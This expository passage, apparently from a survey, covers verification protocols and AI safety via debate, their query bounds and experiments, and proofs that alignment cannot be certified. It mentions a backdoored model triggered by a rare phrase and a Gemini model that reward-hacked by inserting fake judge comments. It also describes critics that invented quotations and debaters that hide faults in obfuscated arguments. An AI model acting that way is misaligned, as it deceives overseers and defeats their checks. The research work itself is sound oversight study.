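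Suppose only half of the inputs ever occur. A dishonest prover can claim that all inputs are equally common, which would make every model equally good. If the checker has far fewer than d examples, hardly any input appears twice, so its sample looks the same as if the claim were true. The sample also fits many different halves, and no model in the class is good for all of them. Checking therefore takes on the order of d examples, and learning takes only a logarithmic factor more.

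The hard part for this class is finding out which inputs are common, which requires no human labels. The result also requires the accepted model to belong to the class. Without this requirement, the prover could propose the rule "always yes", and a few hundred examples would be enough to confirm it.

Most classes lie between these extremes, and nobody has a formula for where each one falls. Bun and colleagues give a protocol for rules made of k separate boxes in a space with a fixed number of dimensions. The number of labels grows roughly in proportion to k^(6/7), which is about 2,700 when k is 10,000. But even in two dimensions, the guarantee includes a power of 1/ε with an exponent of around 1,000, so the saving is only theoretical at any useful accuracy.

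### Letting the prover do the labelling

The checker needs far fewer labels if the correct label always follows a fixed rule and unlabelled inputs are easy to get. In another protocol from Goldwasser and colleagues, the checker sends the prover a large batch of inputs to label and hides among them some that people have already labelled. With 300 hidden examples, the checker has a 95% chance of catching a prover that mislabels 1% of the batch. If it finds no mistakes, it trains a model on the prover's labels. Even if 1% of those labels are wrong and the errors fall where they do the most harm, the model's error on the batch is at most two percentage points above the lowest possible.

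The 300 labels are enough whether d is 10 or 10,000. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of √d/ε², because the proof of that bound uses labels that are partly random. When careful people disagree about a message, a mismatch doesn't show that the prover lied, and the lower bound applies. A written policy that settles almost every case would bring the labels closer to a fixed rule.

Spot checks can also let a checker rely on random examples, which are easier to collect than answers to chosen questions. Some rules are quick to learn by choosing which inputs to ask about but, as far as anyone knows, slow to learn from random examples. Goldwasser and colleagues have the prover answer the chosen questions. The checker designs them so that a random few match examples it already has, and the prover can't tell which.

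Researchers have since applied the idea to other tasks. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025), spot checks reduce the checker's computation from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε², or from a million evaluations to 10,000 when ε is 0.01. In *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026), the prover runs most of a model's evaluation, and the checker tests the reported results against data it obtained independently.

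### When the trusted labels come from people

A prover can reduce the number of labels people must supply, mainly by shrinking the part that depends on d. When labels are noisy, the factor 1/ε² remains. With d = 10,000, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the minimum from about 10,000 labels to a million.

These figures also leave out the prover's own labels. In Mutreja and Shafer's protocol, an honest prover needs on the order of d² log(d/ε)/ε⁴ labelled examples, which is more than ten trillion for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1. Having people provide those too would enormously increase the total human work, so the prover needs another source of labels, such as an AI system. The soundness guarantee doesn't depend on how good these labels are. But if they differ too much from people's labels, the checker will keep rejecting the prover's claims, and people will have done their work without getting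 a model.

All the guarantees define correctness by the checker's labels. Even a prover that knew the right answers couldn't correct a mistake the labellers share, because the checker would count those answers as errors. The checker's examples must also be independent draws that the prover hasn't seen, or the prover could propose a model that does well only on those examples. As in tests for rare failures, the examples must come from the same distribution as the cases the model will handle.

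Even when the distribution is the same, an accepted model may contain a deliberate flaw. If it misbehaves only when a message contains a certain phrase, and the phrase appears in one message in a million, its error rate rises by at most a millionth, far below any ε a checker could practically use. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) starts from this difference between average accuracy and correctness on a particular input, and studies models that prove each answer to a checker as they give it.

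## Judging a debate by reading a few bits

A checker who faces a single prover has to catch its lies without help. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second AI system that wins by exposing the first one's mistakes. Both *debaters* see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which debater gave the most useful true information. Developers would train the debaters by having them play this game many times. The trained system could then answer questions without a debate.

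Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday to explain debate. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because neither debater needs those points to answer the other. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of arguments and replies, but a debate follows only one branch. If both debaters choose their strongest reply at each step, that branch shows which answer the whole tree supports. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say people will have to test.

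"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small test. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, but the judge, an image classifier, did not. Each debater named a digit at the start, then they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge recognised the digit 59.4% of the time. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. When the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge settled on any wrong one, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4%.

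### What two debaters can prove

To work out how much debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a program whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question. Alone, this judge can settle only questions it can answer in polynomial time. With one debater, it can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check once found, such as large sudokus. With two debaters, the first needs a statement that survives every reply the second could make, and each extra round lets the judge settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, the judge can settle every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

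For example, a program can count prime numbers by testing the numbers one at a time and remembering only the total, so it needs little memory but may need an enormous amount of time. Suppose Alice falsely says that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The upper half contains only 11 and 13, so Bob picks it. Alice then divides her three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks 12 to 15 and, after Alice splits that count evenly, 14 to 15. Alice now has to say that 14 or 15 is prime, and the judge checks that number.

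If Alice's total is false, at least one of the parts she divides it into must also be false, so Bob can always pick a false part. A debate over the number of primes below 2^1000 takes 1,000 rounds, although no computer could ever test that many numbers one by one. A checker with a single prover needs unpredictable questions to expose such lies, whereas in a debate Bob's choices expose them.

### How many bits the judge must read

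A judge who reads the whole debate about primes below 2^1000 reads about a million bits, since each of the 1,000 rounds contains a number up to 1,000 bits long. At one bit per second, this takes about 280 hours. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the debate the judge can skip.

The *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question is the smallest number of bits the judge must read to be sure of reaching the right verdict, provided that the debater on the right side plays well. Bits of the input and bits of the transcript both count. The judge follows a fixed plan in which each bit read determines which one to read next. The debate can be any length.

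Suppose the question is whether a system passed all of a million tests, and the input records each result as one bit. Alice says it didn't, and names a test she claims it failed. The judge reads only 21 bits, 20 for the test's number and one for its result. If Alice is wrong, the system passed every test she could name, so she loses.

No method could do much better. The judge's plan starts at one position. The next position depends on the first bit, so there are two possibilities, then four, and so on. A plan that reads k bits can reach at most this many positions:

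1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1

The plan must be able to reach every bit of the input that could affect the answer. Suppose it never reaches position 417, and inputs A and B differ only there, but the right answer is "no" for A and "yes" for B. On both inputs, Alice argues for "no" as an honest debater would on A, and Bob argues for "yes" as an honest debater would on B. The transcript is then the same on both inputs, and so are the bits the judge reads, so the judge gives the same verdict. That verdict is wrong on one of the inputs, even though the debater on the right side played perfectly.

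If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, 2^k − 1 must therefore be at least n, so k is greater than log₂ n. If the answer depends on a million bits, the judge has to read at least 20 of them. Picking one policy in a million also takes 20 yes-or-no questions, but the judge uses these bits to find the right place to look rather than to distinguish between policies.

### Cross-examination

For most questions, no single bit of the input settles the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a method called *cross-examination*, which works for any question that a circuit can answer. A circuit is made of *gates*, each of which takes two bits and produces one by a simple rule. For example, an AND gate produces 1 only if both inputs are 1.

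1. Alice, who argues that the circuit's final output is 0, writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob, who argues that it is 1, names one gate. He can name any gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, or the final gate if Alice has written 1 for it.
3. The judge reads the number of the gate, the output Alice wrote for it and its two inputs. Bob wins if he has found one of these faults, and otherwise Alice wins.

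If the true output is 0, Alice can write the correct values, and Bob will find no fault. If it is 1, Alice can't avoid a fault. She loses immediately if she writes 1 for the final gate. If she writes 0 there, at least one gate must break its rule, because following every rule would give the correct output.

For example, a circuit can check whether 1, 0, 1, 1 contains an odd number of 1s using three XOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs differ. The first gate compares the first two bits, the second compares the last two, and the third compares the results. The correct outputs are 1, 0 and 1. Alice needs the final output to be 0, so she might falsely write 1 for the second gate. The third gate then compares 1 with 1 and correctly outputs 0. But Bob names the second gate, and the judge sees that its inputs are both 1, so its output can't be 1.

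Naming one gate among s takes log₂ s bits, rounded up, and checking it takes three more:

debate query complexity ≤ log₂ s + 3

Debate doesn't help with a four-bit input, since the judge could read the whole input with less effort. For a million bits, the same question takes 999,999 gates, and the judge reads 23 bits, where the minimum is 20. For a computation with 2^30 gates (about a billion), the judge reads at most 33 bits. Doubling the number of gates adds one more bit.

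Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a method in which the debaters take turns choosing a path from the final gate back to the input, and the judge reads one bit per layer of gates. This works well for shallow circuits, but if a circuit has a million gates in 1,000 layers, the judge reads 1,001 bits, compared with 23 under cross-examination.

### Every question that debate can settle

Cross-examination doesn't directly help with the primes below 2^1000, because Alice could never write out a computation that tests them all. But the calculation a careful judge would do on the transcript of the halving debate is much shorter, so Alice can write it out and Bob can name a faulty gate in it. If that calculation has a trillion gates, the judge reads 43 bits.

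The same step works for every debate with a fast judge. If the judge's calculation has n³ gates, naming one takes 3 log₂ n bits, and any other polynomial also gives a constant multiple of log₂ n. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the converse as well. A judge who reads at most a·log₂ n bits has a plan that covers fewer than n^a positions. The debaters can skip every round the plan never looks at, so the debate needs only polynomial length, and the plan fits in a table of polynomial size. Together the two directions give:

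PSPACE/poly = {questions with debate query complexity O(log n)}

The "/poly" means that the judge may use a table that depends on the length of the input but not on its contents. So if debate with a fast judge can settle a question, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows logarithmically with the length of the input.

For a million-bit input, the lower bound is 20 queries, but the upper bound depends on how much work the judge would otherwise do. If that work takes a circuit of n³ gates, where n is the number of input bits, the upper bound is 63 queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they conclude that such an input takes "around 20 queries regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem.

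Debate can still greatly reduce how much the judge reads. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group. Suppose the network has 2^32 users, or about four billion. Alice lists 300 of them, and Bob names two positions on her list whose users aren't friends. The judge reads the two positions (18 bits), the two users' numbers (64 bits) and the pair's entry in the table of friendships (1 bit), for a total of 83 bits. The table has about 2^63 entries, so the lower bound is 63 bits.

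Letting the judge toss coins hardly reduces the number of bits it must read, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time. With a million-bit input, a plan that reads 18 bits covers at most 26% of the positions. Each position has a pair of inputs with opposite answers, and if the plan doesn't cover that position, the judge can't tell the two apart and is wrong on one of them. If all the pairs are equally likely, the judge errs at least 37% of the time, and by Yao's principle random choices don't help. The judge therefore needs at least 19 bits instead of 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the general bound as log₂ n − 3. They also prove that if a judge can decide by reading q bits at random, a judge without coin tosses can do so by reading about q + log₂ N + 10, where N is the combined length of the input and transcript.

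### Why a higher lower bound is hard to prove

Most yes-or-no questions about n bits require the judge to read far more than a logarithmic number of them. Of the 2^(2^1000) possible questions about 1,000 bits, only a tiny fraction have a plan that reads 990 bits or fewer. For nearly all the others, the shortest description is a complete list of the right answers, so they are unlike anything people ask. Finding a specific problem that provably needs more than about log₂ n bits is much harder than showing that such problems exist.

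With cross-examination, the judge needs fewer than log₂(8n) + 3 = log₂ n + 6 bits for any problem that a circuit with fewer than 8n gates can solve. Proving that some problem needs log₂ n + 6 bits is therefore hard, because it would also prove that no circuit with fewer than 8n gates can solve that problem. Such a proof must rule out every circuit that small, including ones that work in ways nobody has thought of. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues published their result, the best proven lower bound for an explicit problem in NP was about 5n gates. For circuits that can use any two-input gate, it was about 3.1n, according to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026).

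The record for Boolean circuits changed in November 2026. OpenAI's paper on the exponent of matrix multiplication also contained a bound for deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that this result leads to the first bound for Boolean circuits that grows faster than n. The new bound is on the order of n(log n)^η for some η above zero. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of the step from OpenAI's theorem to ordinary circuits.

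For long enough inputs, this exceeds 8n, so a debate bound of log₂ n + 6 would no longer set a record. But the inputs may have to be extremely long, because the proof gives no value for η. If η were 0.01, log₂ n would have to exceed 10^90, ignoring constants.

The new circuit bound doesn't raise the number of bits a judge must read, because a question that needs a large circuit can still be settled by a debate in which the judge reads only a few bits. Suppose a list contains a million 40-bit numbers. Alice claims that two of them are equal and gives their positions (40 bits). Bob names a binary digit in which he says they differ (6 bits), and the judge compares the two digits (2 bits). The judge reads 48 bits in total, however many gates a circuit would need. Even if P ≠ NP were proved, the judge would still need to read only a few bits for problems like the Facebook one, since they are all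 in PSPACE.

Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes another result from that month, Anthropic's proof that computing a function called the permanent takes more than polynomially many operations. Though easy to confuse with these results, the proof is about circuits that add and multiply numbers, so it gives no bound for the circuits of yes-or-no gates that Alice and Bob argue about.

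### What the count leaves out

The theorems assume that the honest debater can always find the best move. In the Facebook example, if a group of 300 friends exists but Alice can't find it, she loses, and the judge reaches the wrong verdict even though the judge read the 83 bits correctly. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) points out that the original framework relies on an honest debater who can simulate exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues described their comparison with PSPACE as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve every problem in the class.

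The debaters may also have to write a lot. For a computation with 2^30 gates, Alice writes about a billion bits (134 megabytes), and the judge reads three of those bits. Someone has to store the whole transcript and make sure Alice can't change it after Bob names a gate. Otherwise she could write three values that fit that gate and win every time. The liar in the digit experiment gained a similar advantage from not having to commit to one digit.

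The amount of oversight needed for training depends on the number of debates as well as the bits read in each. At 33 bits each, judging 100,000 debates means reading 3.3 million bits, which takes more than 900 hours at one bit per second. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) that earlier theory mostly assumes the debaters know how the judge decides, whereas in training they have to learn this from the verdicts. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates, but people would still have to judge enough debates to train and check the model.

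Both debaters and the judge must also know exactly what the question means. A circuit can compute whether a number is prime, but nobody has a circuit that computes whether a plan is harmful. To write one, its designers would have to decide what counts as harm, and cross-examination would then enforce their definition, including any mistakes in it. The input must be trustworthy too. As Irving and colleagues note, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody can show the judge the coin.

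Finally, the judge must not make mistakes. Someone who reads each bit correctly 99% of the time reads all 33 correctly only 72% of the time, and a judge who misreads one digit of a gate's number will look in the wrong place.

### When a bit is a human judgement

In cross-examination, reading a bit means looking at a 0 or a 1, and checking a gate takes a few seconds. A person judging a real debate has to decide whether a claim is true, which also yields at most one bit but may take far longer.

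Suppose a safety report rests on 1,024 claims, all of which must be true, and each takes an expert a day to check. Bob uses ten bits to name the claim he disputes, and the expert checks it. The expert's finding, true or false, is the eleventh bit, and it takes almost all the time. Debate still reduces the work from 1,024 days to one. To reduce it further, the debaters would have to break the disputed claim into smaller ones that the expert can check faster.

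A human judge may be able to settle a debate about a mathematical proof by reading only a small part of it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that a certain lemma is wrong, Bob says that it follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow their disagreement to a single inference. The judge may not know what the terms mean but can still see whether the conclusion follows from statements that both debaters accept.

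Many practical claims don't reduce to a single point that a judge can check. A doctor may recommend an operation because of twenty weak signs, so showing that one is unreliable settles little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence. They add that people often find such arguments hard to judge, and that experiments are needed before anyone relies on them.

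Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits a judge would need if some steps were questions about human values instead of logic gates. For such cases, it is more useful to count human judgements separately from bits. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) both count queries, each of which asks for a human judgement on one question. Neither count includes the time a judgement takes or guarantees that it is right. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists "good human input" as a separate requirement.

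## Debate when the debaters have limited computing power

Cross-examination lets the judge read very little, but only if Bob can find the fault in Alice's argument. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, Alice builds a long argument with a fault that neither debater can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose the number has 2,000 digits. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but Alice says it is. She divides the numbers up to its square root, where the smaller factor must be, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but to know which, Bob would have to factor the number, and no published method can do that at this size.

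If Bob picks a range at random each round and Alice splits it into ten, he has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of still being on a false claim after five rounds. He can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument. In this example, Bob could show the judge the fast test. In other cases, a debater may know from experience that a conclusion is wrong but be unable to turn that experience into an argument.

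*Avoiding Obfuscation* reports that such arguments also emerged in earlier debate experiments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore requires a protocol that avoids them.

### Writing everything out, or estimating the odds

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem through cross-examination. Alice gives a complete argument whose steps a person could check, and people judge only the step Bob disputes. Bob can find a wrong step with about as much computing power as Alice used, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

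If people disagree about a step, one verdict isn't enough, so Alice also has to predict how people will vote. Suppose she is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because she expects three quarters of raters to see a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The number of ratings needed is on the order of K², where K limits how much small shifts in human answers can change the conclusion. If the probability of every answer shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final conclusion shifts by at most K points. The constants are very large, and even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step.

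*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out another problem. Even when an AI system could follow a short version of a computation, the version that people can check may be far too long to write.

Prover-estimator debate goes back to splitting claims into parts, but Bob now estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the fault. Alice chooses which part to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward in proportion to his error. A person judges only the part that remains at the end.

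Alice gains almost nothing from hiding a false claim that she can't locate herself. Suppose she hides one among 100 claims, and Bob gives each claim a 99% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.01. If she hides the fault again in the next round, his error falls to 0.0001.

Each debate uses human judgement only in its last round, but Bob may need an enormous amount of computation. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split, and this factor is about a billion for ten parts and about 10^89 for 99. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability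 of its conclusion. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in how the original theorem defined this condition.

### Arguments that depend on a single detail

Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026, in which Bob checks the stability of each split himself. In their example, Alice says that a majority of 99 published papers support a claim. Suppose she says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance (slightly more than 1/4) of finding one that doesn't support the claim.

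If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false paper would overturn the majority. A random check would find that paper only one time in 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain.

The *fractional block sensitivity* of a split, written ρ, is 1 divided by the chance of catching a lie when Bob chooses what to check in the best possible way. To calculate it, Bob gives each part a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If Bob picks parts in proportion to their weights, his chance of picking a false one is at least 1/ρ.

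| What Alice says about 99 parts | Fewest errors that overturn the conclusion | Bob's chance of catching one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 are true, and a majority is needed | 17 of the 66 | about 1/4 | about 4 |
| 50 are true, and a majority is needed | 1 of the 50 | 1/50 | 50 |
| All are true, and all are needed | 1 of the 99 | 1/99 | 99 |

The full protocol works as follows:

1. Alice says whether the original claim is true or false.
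2. She splits the claim into parts and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed in advance on a rule for combining the parts, such as a majority vote. If the rule doesn't lead to the answer Alice is defending, she loses.
3. Bob calculates ρ for the split. If it is above an agreed limit, Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive to small errors.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks one part at random, in proportion to the weights. Alice must now defend her answer on that part, and they repeat the process from step 2.
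5. After d splits, a person judges the part that is left. Alice wins if the person's answer matches hers. (Here d is the number of levels, not the VC dimension.)

An honest Alice always wins if she can split every claim in a way that keeps ρ within the limit and knows the right answer to every part. If her original answer is wrong, at least one of the parts must be wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. The same applies at the next level. After d levels, the chance that the person is looking at a claim on which Alice is wrong is therefore at least:

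(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = 1/ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and five levels, one debate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of exposing the lie. By the rule of three, about 3,070 debates give Bob a 95% chance of exposing it. Li and colleagues put the number of debates needed in general on the order of ρ^d log n, where n is the length of the question and the log n factor makes a missed lie very unlikely. The full tree of claims, with 99 parts at every split, has 99^5 end points, or about 9.5 billion. If every split had a ρ of 50, the number of debates needed would be on the order of 50^5, or about 312 million.

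Prover-estimator debate also needs on the order of ρ^d debates before training gets a useful signal. But the new protocol's guarantee holds for every question instead of on average, and Bob can use the same strategy whatever Alice does.

The limit on ρ excludes some honest arguments as well as false ones. A limit below ten rules out Alice's false argument about the 2,000-digit number, because all ten ranges must be free of factors. It also rules out a correct mathematical proof with 99 necessary steps, for the same reason. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests that debaters could write mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

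### Whose queries the lower bound counts

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better if the debaters and the judge have only *black-box access* to human judgement, which means they can ask for answers but know nothing about how people arrive at them. The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker. This checker sees the whole tree of claims, can question Alice as much as it likes, and makes m queries to human judgement. Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and no two end points ask the same question. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε whatever the human answers are, the checker needs:

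m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 5%, that is at least 922 queries, compared with about 3,070 in the protocol.

The proof is an indistinguishability argument. However the checker chooses its queries, there is a set of end points where reversing the answers would reverse the truth of the original claim, and the checker asks about at least one of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. If it asks about none of them, it sees the same answers whether or not they are reversed, so it gives the same verdict. The bound applies to each tree of claims separately, not only to the hardest one, so Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance-optimal*.

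People may not have to answer all 922 questions, because the bound counts Bob's queries too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that debaters in training predict what a person would say, and only the judge's queries go to real people. If Bob predicts well, he can follow thousands of branches on his own and bring the judge one claim that he expects a person to reject. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could also reduce the judge's queries to one, but would take time proportional to the 9.5 billion end points. If nobody can predict the answers, people have to supply them all. At ten seconds each, 3,070 answers take about eight and a half hours for a single question.

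Earlier theoretical work on debate also treats human judgement as a black box. Li and colleagues conclude that debate can settle a wider class of problems only if researchers relax this assumption. Using the strongest results about interactive proofs would require something like reading the code of human judgement, which they consider implausible, but a weaker assumption about its structure might be enough. They also raise the possibility that Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

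### Assuming some structure

With enough structure, the judge may not need a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) starts from a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single prover can't efficiently convince a checker about every procedure that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being correct, the checker has to check them all.

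Chen and colleagues therefore study *robust* procedures, whose result stays the same even if a small share ε of the answers is wrong. The prover commits to a list of all the questions and answers before it learns which ones the checker will look at. The checker then needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements. If a procedure uses a million judgements and its result stays the same when 1% of them are wrong, a few hundred random checks are enough. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a result that depends on every human answer being right wouldn't mean much. A designer can make a procedure more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

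Robustness is closely related to a low ρ. In the example with 66 supporting papers, the majority holds despite errors about any 16 of the 99 papers. If Bob checked all 99 with equal probability, he would find an error about one time in six. He finds errors more often in Li and colleagues' protocol because he checks only the 66 papers that could overturn the claim. Their protocol also lets Alice split claims as the debate goes on, whereas Chen and colleagues require the whole procedure to be described at the start.

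Chen and colleagues' other result needs only one query, but it assumes that the black box follows a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree ten, for example, agree on at most ten points, so if the prover uses the wrong one, checking one random point out of a million will almost certainly reveal the error. A database can be extended into such a polynomial, but most points on it don't correspond to any entry in the database. If the black box were human judgement, the checker would need answers to "questions" that no person could understand. Chen and colleagues describe the result as a first step towards handling black boxes that a simple machine learning model could learn.

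### Whether real judges reach the right verdict

Experiments so far have used short debates, often with two or three turns, so they don't test arguments with five levels or measure ρ. They do test other assumptions of the theory, including that a judge answers the disputed question correctly.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, and about half of them started with a false general belief about the topic. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Among people who judged the debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another group talked to a single AI system that argued for one of the statements, right or wrong, which is called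 *consultancy*. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The judges' accuracy after a debate was still less than eight percentage points above chance. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of several judges and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. The judge's task is less demanding in the theory than in this experiment, because the judge has to decide only one small claim instead of a whole dispute.

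*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after consultancy. Among people with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when a consultant argued against their initial view.

AI judges benefited less consistently in Carro and colleagues' experiments. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not statistically significant), and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) likewise found that the judge's success on a set of factual questions rose with its general ability.

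Other experiments test whether the honest debater can find the flaw. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about stories that the judge hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after debate and 74% after consultancy. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

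In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired five AI debaters with weaker AI judges on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the debater proposed an answer and another criticised it. The judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, was 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy in three pairings and not significantly different in the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

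The theory also assumes that training leads the debaters to good strategies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

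This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won almost every debate with long criticisms that impressed the judge. Even with the limit, it often invented quotations from the solution when the judge was weaker. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward the critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but made only slow progress at convincing the judge of the truth. In the theory, Bob wins as soon as he points to the fault, but these judges often failed to recognise it.

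## Proofs that alignment cannot be certified in general

The bounds so far concern how much human input a method needs. Some researchers have proved a result that sounds much worse: no procedure, however long it runs, can correctly determine for every AI system whether it is safe. Their proofs build on Turing's result that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

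Turing's proof supposes that someone has written a predictor that can tell whether any program eventually stops. A programmer could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". Either prediction is wrong, so the predictor can't exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies Turing's halting problem to safety. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q in isolation and performs a forbidden action if Q ever stops. The new program is dangerous exactly when Q stops. A checker that could sort all programs into safe and dangerous could therefore tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that impossible, so no such checker exists.

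*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends this to any property that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Suppose the property is "aligned". Whether or not we count a program that runs forever without doing anything visible as aligned, we can choose a program B with the opposite status. We can then write a program that silently runs Q and, if Q stops, behaves like B. If Q never stops, this program runs forever without doing anything visible. If we could determine whether it is aligned, we would therefore know whether Q stops.

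Even a short program can be very hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes one that goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program passes every test of up to a million steps, but it is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. A similar program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem is known to be harmless, because Andrew Wiles proved that theorem in the 1990s. Some programs can therefore be proved harmless even though the general question is undecidable.

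### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021; first posted in 2016) applies Turing's result to AI. It defines a superintelligent machine as a program that can simulate any other program and takes the state of the world as its input. To contain the machine, a controller must stop it whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. The paper uses the same construction, but replaces the instruction to open the safe with one that harms people, and concludes that containment is impossible.

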